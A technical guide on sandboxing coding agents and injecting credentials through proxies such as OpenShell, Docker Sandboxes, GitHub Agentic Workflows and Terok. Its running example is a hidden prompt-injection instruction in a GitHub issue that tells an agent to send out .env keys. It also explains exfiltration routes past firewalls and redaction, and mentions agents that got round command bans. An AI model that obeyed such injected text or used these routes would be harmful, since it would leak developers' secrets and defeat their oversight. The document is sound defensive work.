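OpenShell manages its sandboxes through a gateway, a service outside them that stores the keys. For calls to a language model, it gives the agent a local address, `inference.local`. Based on NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, a request from Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. The developer saves the Anthropic key in a provider record, which is OpenShell's term for a stored credential and its settings.
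2. The developer links `inference.local` to that record and chooses a model.
3. Claude Code starts inside the sandbox with `https://inference.local` as its provider's address and the word `unused` as its API key.
4. Claude Code sends a prompt to the path `/v1/messages` at that address.
5. OpenShell's "privacy router" checks the method and path. For Anthropic, it accepts only POST requests to `/v1/messages`.
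6. The router discards the dummy key and nearly all other headers, sets the model, and adds the real key.
7. The router sends the request to Anthropic and returns the response to Claude Code.

The agent and the provider therefore see different versions of the same request:

| Part of the request | What the agent sends | What Anthropic receives |
|---|---|---|
| Address | `inference.local` | Anthropic's own API address |
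| API key | `unused` | The developer's real key |
| Model | Any name | The model the developer chose |
| Other headers | Anything | Only `anthropic-version` and `anthropic-beta` |
| Prompt | The full text | The same text |

To Anthropic, this looks like any other request from the developer's account.

This route would also have stopped the Claude Cowork theft, in which an injected instruction made the agent upload a file using the attacker's API key. The router blocks the upload path and would have replaced the attacker's key anyway. But it protects only requests to `inference.local`. If the network policy also allows api.anthropic.com, the agent can contact Anthropic directly, and an attacker's key would presumably pass. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* says Claude Code works with the default policy unchanged, which suggests that the policy allows Anthropic's API. A developer who uses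 `inference.local` should therefore write a policy without that entry. Codex users have to write their own policy in any case, because the default doesn't cover Codex.

NVIDIA also uses this route in NemoClaw, a package that runs agents inside OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, the agent has only the address `inference.local`, and OpenShell on the host forwards each request to the provider the developer chose during setup.

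### Placeholders for other keys

`inference.local` handles only models, but an agent also needs keys for services such as GitHub. For these services, OpenShell puts a placeholder in the environment variable that would normally hold the key. When the agent sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

NVIDIA's *Providers* describes two checks on each of these requests. The network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and the key's record must list the destination's host, port and path. For example, OpenShell's built-in GitHub record lists api.github.com and github.com. If the network policy also allows a file-sharing site, the agent can send files there, but the proxy refuses any request there that includes the GitHub placeholder and records a security finding. The finding leaves out the key and the placeholder so that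 neither can be stolen from the log.

OpenShell also blocks requests with placeholders that have expired or that it doesn't recognise. A key with no listed destination doesn't work unless the developer ties it to one in the sandbox's policy.

The proxy replaces placeholders with real keys in headers and web addresses. Developers can also turn on replacement in request bodies for a given destination. Leaving it off is safer for sites where people publish text, because the proxy would otherwise replace a placeholder in a comment with the real key.

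The proxy can replace the placeholder only if it can read the request. If the developer turns off TLS interception for a destination, or the program uses a protocol other than HTTP, the placeholder stays in place and the login fails. NVIDIA's documentation describes a separate method for Amazon's cloud, in which the proxy signs requests with the real key, as Claude Code's proxy does. A database password would still need to be handled another way.

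### OpenShell's network policy

OpenShell blocks every outbound connection that its policy doesn't allow, except those to `inference.local`. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that each entry in the policy lists destinations and the programs that may contact them. A connection has to match a destination and a program in the same entry. If one entry lets `gh` contact GitHub and another lets `pip` contact the Python package index, `pip` can't contact GitHub.

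httpjail and the built-in proxies of Claude Code and Codex apply one set of rules to every program. The extra check is useful against a package's install script that makes its own connections. It probably does less against code that knows about the policy, because a script can start `gh` and let it make the connection.

How closely the proxy inspects a connection depends on the destination's `protocol` setting:

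| Setting | What the policy can restrict |
|---|---|
| None | Host, port and program |
| `rest` | Also the HTTP method, path and query parameters |
| `graphql` | Also the type of operation, its name and its top-level fields |

A developer can easily leave this setting out, as NVIDIA's example for Python packages does. That is reasonable for the two hosts in the example, but registry.npmjs.org also accepts uploads, so the developer should choose `rest` for it and allow only reads.

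With the `graphql` setting, OpenShell reads the request body, so it can allow queries while refusing changes. This solves the problem httpjail had with `gh issue view 42`. If any operation in a request breaks a rule, OpenShell refuses the whole request.

NVIDIA's sample GitHub policy limits most writing through the REST API to two repositories, but its GraphQL rules allow any operation that adds a comment, whichever repository the comment is for. The agent could therefore post data on any public issue where the token lets it comment. A developer who copies the sample should remove `addComment` unless the agent needs it.

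The policy also limits the agent to the folders on two lists, one read-only and one read-write, which the kernel enforces through Landlock. In `best_effort` mode, OpenShell skips any listed path that doesn't exist and applies the remaining rules. In `hard_requirement` mode, it refuses to start the sandbox if a path is missing or the kernel lacks the features it needs. The second mode seems better for a machine that holds secrets because it fails closed.

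Developers have to recreate the sandbox to change its file rules, but they can change network rules while the agent works. The log records the host, port, program and reason for each refusal, so a missing rule is fairly easy to find. Tightening a rule doesn't cut off an uninspected stream that is already open, so after a suspected leak it would be safer to stop the sandbox than to edit its policy.

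With NemoClaw, OpenShell instead asks the operator to approve or refuse each unlisted destination, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. The developer doesn't have to predict every host, but this brings back the kind of approval prompts that Claude Code's users nearly always accepted.

### The issue comment in OpenShell

In the running example, the developer now moves the model provider's key from `.env` to a provider record, puts the GitHub token in a second record, and sets the application to call `inference.local`. The policy lets `gh` send queries to GitHub and allows nothing else.

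The agent runs `gh issue view 42`. The request contains a placeholder, both checks pass, and GitHub receives the real token. GitHub returns the issue, which contains the hidden instruction. If the model follows it, the agent opens `.env` and finds a dummy value. It then tries to send this value to the stranger's server, but the proxy blocks the connection without asking anyone for approval. Posting the file on GitHub also fails, because the policy allows only queries.

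`npm test` still works, because the application gets its real key through the same route as the agent. The setup may need some adjustment, since each gateway has only one provider and one model behind `inference.local`. If the agent uses Anthropic and the application uses OpenAI, one of them has to use a placeholder instead. If both use Anthropic but expect different models, OpenShell overrides one of the choices, and a test could fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

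### Using a key without having it

Credential injection prevents an agent from copying a key, but the agent can still use it. In the running example, an injected instruction could make the agent send thousands of prompts at the developer's expense. With a more permissive GitHub policy, the agent could also delete branches or publish private code. The proxy would add the real key to each request because the key and the destination are both correct.

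An agent that misuses a key through the proxy is still much less dangerous than a thief with a copy of the key, who can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it. The agent can use the key only while the sandbox runs, and only for requests that the policy allows. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by setting a spending limit at the provider and using a token with few permissions.

Injection also doesn't protect data other than keys. The agent has to read source code and customer records to work on them, and it can send them to any permitted host that accepts uploads. The model provider receives whatever the agent puts in its prompts.

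Moving a key into a provider record doesn't delete copies in old .env files or test fixtures, and the agent can read any that are in the project folder. Before the first run, the developer should search the folder for the key, and ideally replace the key and store only the new one in OpenShell.

A service can also return a key to the agent, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. OpenShell's proxy doesn't alter responses, so the agent would presumably see the real key. Docker's proxy looks for some keys in responses and masks them.

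### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine. The product isn't open source, according to *Docker Sandboxes*, an overview based partly on reverse engineering. But its design is similar enough to OpenShell's that its failures are instructive.

The command `sbx secret set` stores the developer's key in the operating system's keychain. Inside the virtual machine, the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. The agent sends its request to the provider's normal address, and a proxy on the host overwrites the login header with the real key. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy does this only for HTTPS, so the real key never crosses the network unencrypted.

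A user who tested Docker Sandboxes for DZone searched the sandbox's environment for keys and tokens and found none, even though the agent made authenticated requests throughout the session. The tester also found that the network policy filtered web traffic by hostname. Docker's November 2026 release notes also mention rules on paths and query parameters, so developers can now filter traffic more specifically.

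In the running example, Docker gives much the same result as OpenShell. The developer stores the model key and the GitHub token on the host and removes the key from .env. The agent can fetch the issue, but it has no real key to send to the stranger. The application can keep calling its usual provider, which is simpler than redirecting it to a local address.

The GitHub token needs more care because Docker's proxy adds it to requests for six domains, including gist.github.com, where users publish snippets of text. An attacker who injects instructions into the agent might not obtain the token, but could still use it to publish the project's files unless a narrower rule prevents this. Limiting the token to reading one repository would help more than any change to the proxy.

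Docker handles SSH keys similarly. The private key stays on the host, and programs in the sandbox can request signatures. They can't copy the key, but they can use it to log in to any server that the network policy allows.

For custom secrets, which developers define for services that Docker doesn't support, the proxy also masks the key in responses, both in its original form and in three common encodings. Docker warns that the proxy can't catch every form, such as a key split between two fields.

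Docker has also limited where the proxy inserts custom secrets. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* said that the proxy replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request. The current version says it does so only in chosen headers, so the proxy no longer replaces a placeholder in the text of a comment.

### CVE-2026-136998: an approval that the proxy didn't check

Docker Sandboxes can run "kits", which are packaged agent configurations. A kit specifies which keys the agent needs and which domains should receive them. When a developer first runs a kit from a third party, Docker asks them to approve both. Docker added this step in version 0.43.0, on 15 September 2026. That version saves the approved domains in a file.

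Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the application security company Endor Labs, found that the proxy never used the saved domains. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, then sent the key to whatever domain the current version of the kit named. If a kit's author, or someone who had taken over the author's account, changed that domain in an update, the proxy would send the developer's real key to the new domain without prompting the developer again.

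Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a test server. The approval remained valid even after Kennedy deleted the sandbox. Network policy wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the third party that controlled the key's destination could also use a kit update to add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist without a prompt.

The log wouldn't have helped much either, because it recorded an ordinary permitted connection and didn't show that the proxy had added a key. An unfamiliar hostname might have been a clue, but only to someone who knew which hosts the kit was supposed to use.

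Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reproduces Docker's entry for the flaw in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Docker doesn't seem to have published a separate advisory. The entry lists every version from 0.43.0 up to, but not including, 0.55.0 as affected, and The Hacker News adds that this applies on macOS, Windows and Linux. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. As of 1 December, there were no reports of attacks.

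凤凰网's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) lists all thirteen services that use the affected code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Google and Mistral. Kennedy tested only Anthropic. Nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which store their keys separately, had the same flaw.

The severity scores vary quite a lot. They use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10:

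| Scored by | CVSS version | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, at first | 3.1 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Kennedy, corrected | 3.1 | 8.2 | High |
| Kennedy | 4.0 | 6.9 | Medium |
| Docker | 4.0 | 5.6 | Medium |

Kennedy lowered the first score because the developer has to fetch the malicious kit, whereas the original score was based on an attack over the network. Kennedy's version 4.0 score is higher than the other one because it counts the harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is the main reason to steal a key, so the higher score seems closer to what a victim would care about. The flaw affected only people who had approved a third-party kit and then ran a modified version of it. Developers who used only Docker's built-in agents weren't exposed.

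Docker's earlier documentation contained a hint of the problem. It stated that `sbx` would ask for approval if a kit requested new domains, as a developer would expect. But it also described the saved entry as "only an approval record" whose presence authorised the use of the key. In the current version, the saved domains control where the proxy can send the key.

According to 凤凰网, the fix makes the proxy follow the approved destinations, which are listed separately for API keys and OAuth, a login method that issues tokens. If an approval lists no destination, Docker treats the approval as missing. Under the current documentation, every third-party kit also needs approval, whereas kits in the oldest format used to receive keys without it.

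SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) recommends upgrading, reviewing old approvals, and replacing keys if there are signs of suspicious activity. I would replace the keys even without such signs, because the log recorded so little.

Anyone who ran an updated third-party kit on an affected version should probably replace the keys the kit could use. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox by default, so all of the developer's agents may well share a stolen key.

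### Checking the key and the destination together

A proxy that adds keys should check the combination of key and destination on every request. If it only checks hosts against an allowlist and keys against a list of approved services, any approved key can still go to any allowed host.

The number of wrong key-domain pairs grows quickly as services are added. Docker's documentation lists 11 built-in services with 31 domains between them. A developer who stored a key for each service would have 11 × 31 = 341 possible pairs, of which only 31 are intended. A proxy with separate lists of keys and domains would also accept the other 310.

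The check has to happen on every request because configurations change after the developer approves them. OpenShell's proxy checks each request, and OpenShell's built-in records are read-only. Developers can edit custom records, and a change applies to every sandbox that uses that type of record. Someone who imports a stranger's updated record without reading it could still send a key to the wrong place, but they would have to run the update themselves.

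fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a smaller tool on the same principle, in which each rule names a secret and where it may go. It starts Claude Code or Codex with placeholders but warns that this doesn't stop other access by the same user. An agent could therefore still find the real key elsewhere on the machine, so fnox needs a sandbox around it.

A key with no listed destination should be unusable. In Claude Code's `mask` mode, however, leaving out `injectHosts` lets the key go to every allowed host. Docker moved towards the safer default in November 2026, when version 0.51.0 stopped inserting custom secrets that had no destination and version 0.55.0 did the same for approvals.

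The proxy should also log each use of a key, with the key's name, the destination and the program that made the request. A log of refusals alone would have missed the Docker flaw, because Docker's proxy allowed every request that sent a key to the wrong destination. With a full log, a developer could search for any use of the Anthropic key outside Anthropic's domains. Reports on version 0.55.0 don't mention a change to Docker's log.

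Two other flaws in stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a list of the product's published vulnerabilities, show what else a proxy has to get right:

- **Keys supplied by the agent.** The proxy could forward a key from inside the sandbox alongside the one it added. A service might then act on the attacker's key and store the data in the attacker's account, as in the Cowork theft. The remedy is to remove every login header that the proxy didn't write.
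- **Traffic outside the proxy.** The allowlist covered web requests but not DNS lookups, so data could leave inside the names that a program looked up. httpjail's dummy DNS answers close this route.

stack.watch counts 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes in 2026. That doesn't show that the product is worse than its competitors, because a product that researchers examine closely will have more published flaws.

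### Tuskira's AI Agent Gateway and Wirken

Tuskira's open-source AI Agent Gateway injects credentials for MCP servers as well as model providers. Teams often copy the same keys into the configuration of every agent on every laptop. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AI Agent Gateway*, the agent instead sends each tool call to the gateway with a gateway key and the name of a profile, which lists the permitted tools. If the profile permits the tool, the gateway takes the real credential from an encrypted store and adds it to the call. Otherwise, it returns an error and logs the attempt.

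The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent. If an injected instruction names one and the agent tries to call it, the gateway refuses the call.

The agent does hold the gateway key, so that key becomes worth stealing. By default, the key isn't tied to a profile, and anyone who has it can request any profile. Once the developer ties it to one profile, a stolen key gives access only to the tools on that profile's list. Tuskira's sample profile for automated builds lists a single tool.

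The demonstration setup also saves the text of model requests and responses, up to one mebibyte each. If a user pastes a .env file into a prompt, the gateway stores another copy of the keys. One setting turns off this saving.

Wirken, another open-source gateway, connects agents to messaging apps such as Signal and Slack. According to Pogorelec's *Wirken* (2026), the gateway keeps credentials in an encrypted vault, so neither the agent nor the model handles them. Shell commands run in a temporary container with no network access, and Wirken blocks them if the container isn't available. It also writes each action to a signed log before carrying it out.

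In the running example, a shell command in Wirken couldn't send anything to the stranger. But MCP servers and the program that calls the model make their own connections, which the container's limits don't cover. Claude Code's sandbox has a similar gap. An agent that can't upload a file from the shell might still be able to upload it through an MCP server.

Wirken's prompt-injection detector doesn't close this gap, because it flags suspicious text but still lets it through. Users also may not expect that in a shared channel, one person's approval of certain actions covers everyone who writes there until the approval expires.

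A developer could limit outbound traffic by running all of Wirken, including its MCP servers, behind a separate egress firewall. The firewall would have to allow connections to the messaging services and the model provider, so an agent could still send data through those.

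## GitHub's agent firewall: agents in automated workflows

Just as a firewall around Wirken has to leave the messaging services open, a firewall around an agent that works on GitHub has to leave GitHub open. Many such agents now run unattended. When something happens in a repository, such as a new issue, GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, starts a temporary virtual machine called a runner. The runner carries out jobs the maintainers have defined. The open-source project GitHub Agentic Workflows lets one of those jobs be a coding agent.

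Maintainers describe the agent's task in a Markdown file, with settings at the top for triggers, permissions and network access. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. The agent can be Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Pi or GitHub's Copilot. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to 28 October 2026, after a technical preview in February and a public preview in June.

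### A stranger can start the agent

In the running example, the developer asked for a bug fix and the agent came across the stranger's comment while working on it. In an automated workflow, the comment itself can start the agent, and no one is there to approve commands. Claude Code's sandbox can prompt the user about an unfamiliar host, but a rule on an unattended runner has to either allow or refuse the connection.

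The stranger can also keep trying, and in the Gray Swan benchmark repeated attempts succeeded far more often than single ones. Rojas reports that GitHub's default spending cap is $10 per run, so a stranger who opens 100 issues on a public repository, which is free, could cost the maintainers up to $1,000.

The runner usually holds a GitHub token and any other secrets the workflow needs. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the project's security design, explains that everything in an Actions job normally shares one trust domain, so an agent could read other components' credentials from environment variables and configuration files. GitHub therefore designed the system assuming that the agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it legitimately has.

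One defence is to hide strangers' text from the agent. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, by default agents on public repositories can read only content from owners, members and collaborators, plus anything a trusted reviewer has approved with a label. This "integrity filter" would hide the stranger's comment in the running example.

But sorting new issues, one of the main uses GitHub advertises, mostly means reading what strangers wrote. Maintainers who want an agent to do this have to loosen the filter, as GitHub's example of automated repository maintenance does. Approving issues one at a time is safer, but a reviewer can miss an instruction that isn't visible on the page.

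GitHub also cleans the text of the issue or comment that starts a run. It turns hidden HTML comments into plain text and replaces links to unlisted domains with "(redacted)". The redaction might remove the address of the stranger's server, but the instruction would still reach the agent.

### The containers

Agentic Workflows splits the runner into containers so that the agent doesn't share a trust domain with the secrets:

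| Container | What it does | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Runs the coding agent and its commands | None, by design |
| Agent Workflow Firewall | Checks outbound web connections against an allowlist | None needed |
| API proxy | Passes requests to the model provider | The model key |
| MCP gateway | Starts MCP servers in their own containers and passes calls to them | The MCP servers' tokens |

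The API proxy and the gateway do much the same job as the credential-injecting proxies in OpenShell and Docker Sandboxes.

The firewall uses Squid, a long-established open-source web proxy. Packet rules in the Linux kernel redirect the agent's web traffic to Squid, so a program can't bypass it by ignoring the proxy environment variables. Before launching the agent, the setup process drops its permission to change those rules.

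GitHub Next, the research group that started the project, lists three enforcement points in its *Security Architecture*: packet rules on the host, more rules in the agent's container, and Squid's domain list. It argues that an attacker has to defeat all three to exfiltrate data. That is true when the data is sent to a server that isn't on the allowlist. But a request to a permitted host passes all three checks, so the extra layers don't help if the list is too broad.

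The firewall fails closed if the agent's container dies. GitHub Next identifies only one case in which it fails open, when someone with root access to the host removes the rules. Since the general release, maintainers have also been able to run the agent in a small virtual machine.

Developers can use the firewall by itself on any Linux machine with Docker and administrator rights. They put `awf` and a list of allowed domains in front of the command they want to confine. Listing a domain also allows all its subdomains, which makes the list shorter but easier to get wrong. A sample command in GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, the tool's manual, runs Copilot with googleapis.com allowed. That also allows access to Google's cloud storage service, where any customer can receive files.

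### One model call and one package download

Suppose the maintainers of the small web application have a workflow that runs Claude Code on new bug reports. A model call goes through these steps:

1. The workflow gives the model key to the API proxy and sets Claude Code to send its model requests there.
2. Claude Code sends a prompt to the API proxy without the key.
3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request, which still has to pass the firewall's network rules.
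4. The provider's response comes back through the proxy, which logs details of the exchange.

GitHub warns that the API proxy isn't an authentication boundary against other code in the agent's container. An install script running there could presumably send prompts through the proxy at the maintainers' expense, although it couldn't copy the key.

For the package download, the agent runs `npm install`:

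1. npm opens a connection to registry.npmjs.org.
2. The kernel redirects the connection to Squid.
3. Squid compares the hostname with the workflow's allowlist. The default list covers basic infrastructure such as certificates and Ubuntu packages, so the maintainers have added `node`, a ready-made bundle of hosts for JavaScript packages.
4. Squid relays the encrypted traffic and logs the connection.
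5. If the package has an install script, the script runs in the agent's container under the same network rules.

The third step checks only the hostname, so it would also let an upload through. The agent has no npm token of its own, but an injected instruction could supply the attacker's, as in the Cowork theft.

GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes an `ssl-bump` option, off by default, that intercepts TLS and lets maintainers allow particular URLs. It wouldn't cleanly separate reading an npm package from publishing one, because both use the same URL with different HTTP methods, and the documented rules match only URLs.

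The fix is simpler for Python. Allowing pypi.org also allows its upload host, upload.pypi.org, because the firewall includes subdomains. Blocked domains override allowed ones, so adding upload.pypi.org to the `blocked` list blocks uploads there and leaves downloads working.

### Leaks through the repository

Even a perfect allowlist wouldn't prevent every leak, because the agent's job is to write to the repository. GitHub warns that a prompt-injected agent could hide a secret in an issue, a pull request or a comment. On a public repository, the stranger could then read it there. Run logs and saved output files can also leak secrets.

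Private code can also leak this way. In July 2026, Baba Aissa reported in *« Les garde-fous de GitHub ne fonctionnaient pas comme prévu »* that researchers had found a way to extract data from private repositories without logging in, by tricking the agent that answered issues.

GitHub's main answer is to let the agent request changes but not make them, a system that GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes. If the agent wants to comment on the bug report, this happens:

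1. The agent, whose access to GitHub is read-only, sends its comment to a dedicated MCP server, which saves it as a request.
2. When the agent has finished, a redaction step searches the saved files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets. It replaces each with its first three characters and some asterisks. This step runs even if the workflow has failed.
3. A detection model, in a separate job without write access, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the agent's requests and code changes. Unless it finishes and returns a "safe" verdict, nothing gets published.
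4. Fixed filters check the request against the maintainers' limits and remove links to unlisted domains.
5. Another job, with permission to write to issues and nothing else, posts the comment.

The maintainers list the kinds of writes they want to allow, such as comments or new pull requests, and the system rejects everything else before it reaches GitHub's API. If the workflow in the running example allowed only comments, the agent could not put a key in a new pull request. The maintainers can also cap the number of writes, such as three pull requests per run. The cap prevents spam but does little to stop key leaks, because a single comment can contain many keys.

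Like Pipelock's search for exact values, the redaction step works for secrets in any format, but it misses any that the agent has encoded or split. It also searches only for secrets that the workflow file refers to, so it may miss a key that someone once committed to the repository. Maintainers can add a scanner such as TruffleHog to the detection job to look for such keys.

Showing three characters is harmless for a long random key but matters more for a short password. For a password of eight random letters and digits, it reduces the number of possibilities from about 218 trillion to 916 million, which a computer can try quickly if the attacker can test guesses offline.

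The detection model could catch an encoded key by flagging a block of random-looking text that doesn't belong in a comment about a login bug. But the attacker may have influenced the text it reads, so an injection could target the detection model as well. The model can't write anything itself, so the worst result is a wrong verdict. GitHub doesn't seem to have published how many leaks the model catches or how often it blocks harmless work.

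None of these filters is well suited to catching private source code, which doesn't match a stored secret and can look normal in a comment about a bug. It is safer to keep an agent that reads strangers' issues from accessing private repositories. For workflows that need several repositories, the general release added "enclaves", which Rojas describes as a way to prevent leaks between repositories.

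### Code that runs after the agent has finished

A pull request can also leak a secret later. The agent could change a test to send out every environment variable. The test is harmless in the agent's container, which has no secrets and a restricted network. But many repositories automatically run their full test suite on each pull request, in a separate job that may have real keys and no firewall.

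By default, pull requests from Agentic Workflows don't trigger these automatic tests, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, so a maintainer has time to read the change first. This is the same `npm test` problem as in the five-line policy, except that the maintainer sees the contents of the test file as well as the command. Maintainers who turn on automatic tests for the agent's pull requests lose the chance to review the change before it runs, so they should keep secrets out of those test jobs.

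Maintainers can also undo other parts of the design. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) says the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs that maintainers add. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends strict mode for production. This mode blocks write permissions for the agent and applies secure network defaults. Maintainers can also require a person to review the requested changes before any write job runs.

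That review seems more useful than approving each command. The reviewer makes one decision per run, sees the finished comment or code change, and can take as long as they need. They could still start approving out of habit if the agent opens 30 harmless pull requests a week. GitHub tells users to supervise the workflows carefully and use them at their own risk.

### The firewall of Copilot's cloud agent

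Copilot's cloud agent is a more packaged product that also runs in GitHub Actions. A developer gives it a task, and it works on a branch and proposes its changes in a pull request. It has its own firewall, which is on by default but covers less than the one in Agentic Workflows:

| | Agentic Workflows | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts allowed by default | Basic infrastructure | GitHub hosts that Copilot needs, plus a recommended allowlist |
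| Rules on web addresses | With TLS interception, off by default | Yes, in custom entries |
| MCP servers | In separate containers, with their own allowlists | Not covered |
| Who sets the rules | The workflow's author | Repository and organisation administrators |

The recommended allowlist includes package registries for 12 programming languages, operating-system packages, container registries, certificate authorities and the hosts from which a browser-testing tool downloads browsers. It lets the agent install most dependencies without setup. But some of these hosts also accept uploads. Docker Hub, for example, lets any account holder publish a container image, so allowing it carries the same risk as allowing GitHub did under the three-domain policy. A team that uses only Python would be safer turning the recommended list off and adding the few hosts it needs.

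A custom entry can be a domain, which includes its subdomains, or a full web address, which limits the agent to one host and to paths below the given one. If the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The warning makes a missing entry easy to find and might also be the first sign of an injection.

Until April 2026, administrators had to configure the firewall separately in each repository. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced controls that let an organisation force the firewall on, turn the recommended list on or off, add shared entries and stop repositories from adding their own. The defaults leave every choice to the repositories, so an organisation gets no extra protection until it changes them. Even if an organisation forces the firewall on, a repository's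 administrator can still allow a broad domain unless it also disables custom rules.

GitHub says the firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, and only inside the Actions environment. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts. GitHub adds that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it isn't a comprehensive security solution.

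GitHub says it exempts MCP servers from the firewall to balance security and usability. That tradeoff is questionable for a server that can fetch arbitrary web pages, since a key can be leaked in a page's URL. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers either, but a developer can run all of Claude Code in a container. Copilot users have less control over the machine, so their main remedy is to enable only MCP servers that can't send data to arbitrary hosts.

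Because setup steps are exempt from the firewall, a team can install all its packages during setup and then give the agent a much shorter allowlist, perhaps with no package registries at all. But every install script then runs without the firewall, and s1ngularity began with an install script. This arrangement is therefore good only if the setup steps hold no valuable secrets. GitHub makes that easier by not automatically passing the repository's automation secrets to the agent.

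### An agent without secrets still needs its tools

GitHub wanted agents in Agentic Workflows to have no access to secrets, and describes a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". A coding agent needs compilers, interpreters, scripts and the repository's files. A nearly empty container would be safest, but the workflow would then have to install those tools inside it, and GitHub would have to loosen the firewall to allow the hosts they come from.

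GitHub chose to share the runner's installed tools with the agent. *Under the hood* describes mounting the runner's whole file system read-only and covering selected paths with empty folders. GitHub's *Security Architecture* instead describes giving the agent read-only access to only some system directories, and read-write access to the home directory and `/tmp`. The two documents may describe different versions.

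Covering selected paths leaves a credential readable if it is stored somewhere nobody thought to cover. The home directory is the obvious concern because it holds saved logins. A new runner from GitHub should have few secrets there, but an earlier step that logs in to a cloud service may leave a credential file behind. An organisation's own long-lived runner could hold many more. Maintainers can reduce this risk by logging in to other services in a separate job on a separate machine.

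GitHub also records sensitive actions in the agent's container, including access to environment variables. After a suspected leak, these records could show whether the agent had looked for a key, even if the firewall's log contained only permitted connections.

In the running example, the stranger could now steal very little through the comment. Git normally ignores the .env file, so the runner's copy of the repository doesn't include it. The model key is in the API proxy, and the GitHub token is in the MCP gateway. But `npm test` needs the application's own key, and without that key the agent can't fully check its fix.

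The maintainers could put that key in the agent's environment. The tests would pass, but a prompt-injected agent could then read the key, encode it and request a comment containing it. The exact-match search would miss the encoded key, leaving the detection model as the last check. It seems better to have the agent run only the tests that work with a dummy key. The ordinary test job can run the rest with the real key after a maintainer has read the pull request. The agent then sometimes proposes a fix that fails a test it couldn't run, and someone has to send it back.

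## Terok: limiting what the agent's credentials can do

Terok is an open-source environment for running coding agents on a Linux machine. Researchers at the Center for Advanced Systems Understanding in Germany started it in late 2025. GitHub keeps write access away from its workflow agents by having a separate job publish their changes, and Terok does something similar with a local copy of the repository.

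Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that a coding agent is most useful when it can compile, test and correct its own work without asking anyone. They think requiring approval for every command would remove that benefit. They also distrust lists of forbidden commands, citing reports of agents that got around a ban on git by calling it from a Python script. Terok therefore lets the agent run any command and limits what those commands can reach.

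### Four safeguards

The authors treat the agent, any instructions injected into it and all the code it writes as untrusted. They trust the host machine, its kernel and the container software. They number Terok's safeguards from one to four:

1. **An isolated container.** Each task gets its own container, which runs without administrator rights under Podman, an open-source container tool. A small virtual machine is available as an experimental option.
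2. **An egress firewall.** It blocks every connection that isn't on the task's allowlist, shows the developer a desktop notification with a choice to allow or deny, and keeps a log.
3. **A git mirror.** The agent pulls from and pushes to a copy of the repository on the developer's machine, not GitHub.
4. **A credential vault.** The real keys stay on the host, and a proxy adds them to requests, as in OpenShell.

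The authors call the container the primary safeguard and say they first assumed it would be enough. It keeps the agent away from the developer's home directory, but it doesn't protect a key that the agent needs inside the container.

This order makes sense for protecting a computer from a hijacked agent. For preventing API key leaks, the vault should probably rank higher, because a key that never enters the container can't leave through a permitted host.

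Terok's *Security* states that no real keys enter the containers, but Terok's *Vault Integration* lists exceptions. CodeRabbit, a code-review tool, receives its real key because its program can't use a different server address. Copilot doesn't go through the vault yet. Developers who log in to Claude Code with a subscription must either expose the real token or lose some features.

The firewall can also be turned off. Terok's *Shield Security Guide* distinguishes a firewall that is "down", which allows all traffic but still logs it, from one that is disabled, which logs nothing. One setting takes the firewall down automatically when a task runs, so it's worth checking whether it's up before giving an agent anything sensitive.

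Terok had reached version 0.10.1 by November 2026. It supports Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and several other agents, and has an emergency stop command, `terok panic`. Nobody seems to have measured how well Terok works. Vyskočil and colleagues match each safeguard to the risks it should reduce, but report no attack tests, counts of finished tasks or figures for delay. Their reasoning is mostly convincing, but it doesn't establish how often developers click "allow" on a notification they should have refused.

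The gap extends beyond Terok. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and proposes measuring wrongly denied actions and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on how agents should get their credentials.

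### How the mirror replaces a push token

An agent that pushes code to GitHub normally needs a credential that can write there. With the mirror, it doesn't:

1. Terok copies the repository from GitHub to the developer's machine, using an SSH key that stays outside the container.
2. The agent clones the repository from this mirror.
3. It edits, tests and commits, then pushes a branch to the mirror with a token for that one task.
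4. The developer reads the finished change.
5. If the change is acceptable, the developer pushes it to GitHub with their own login.

An attacker who stole the agent's git token could use it only with a service on the developer's own machine.

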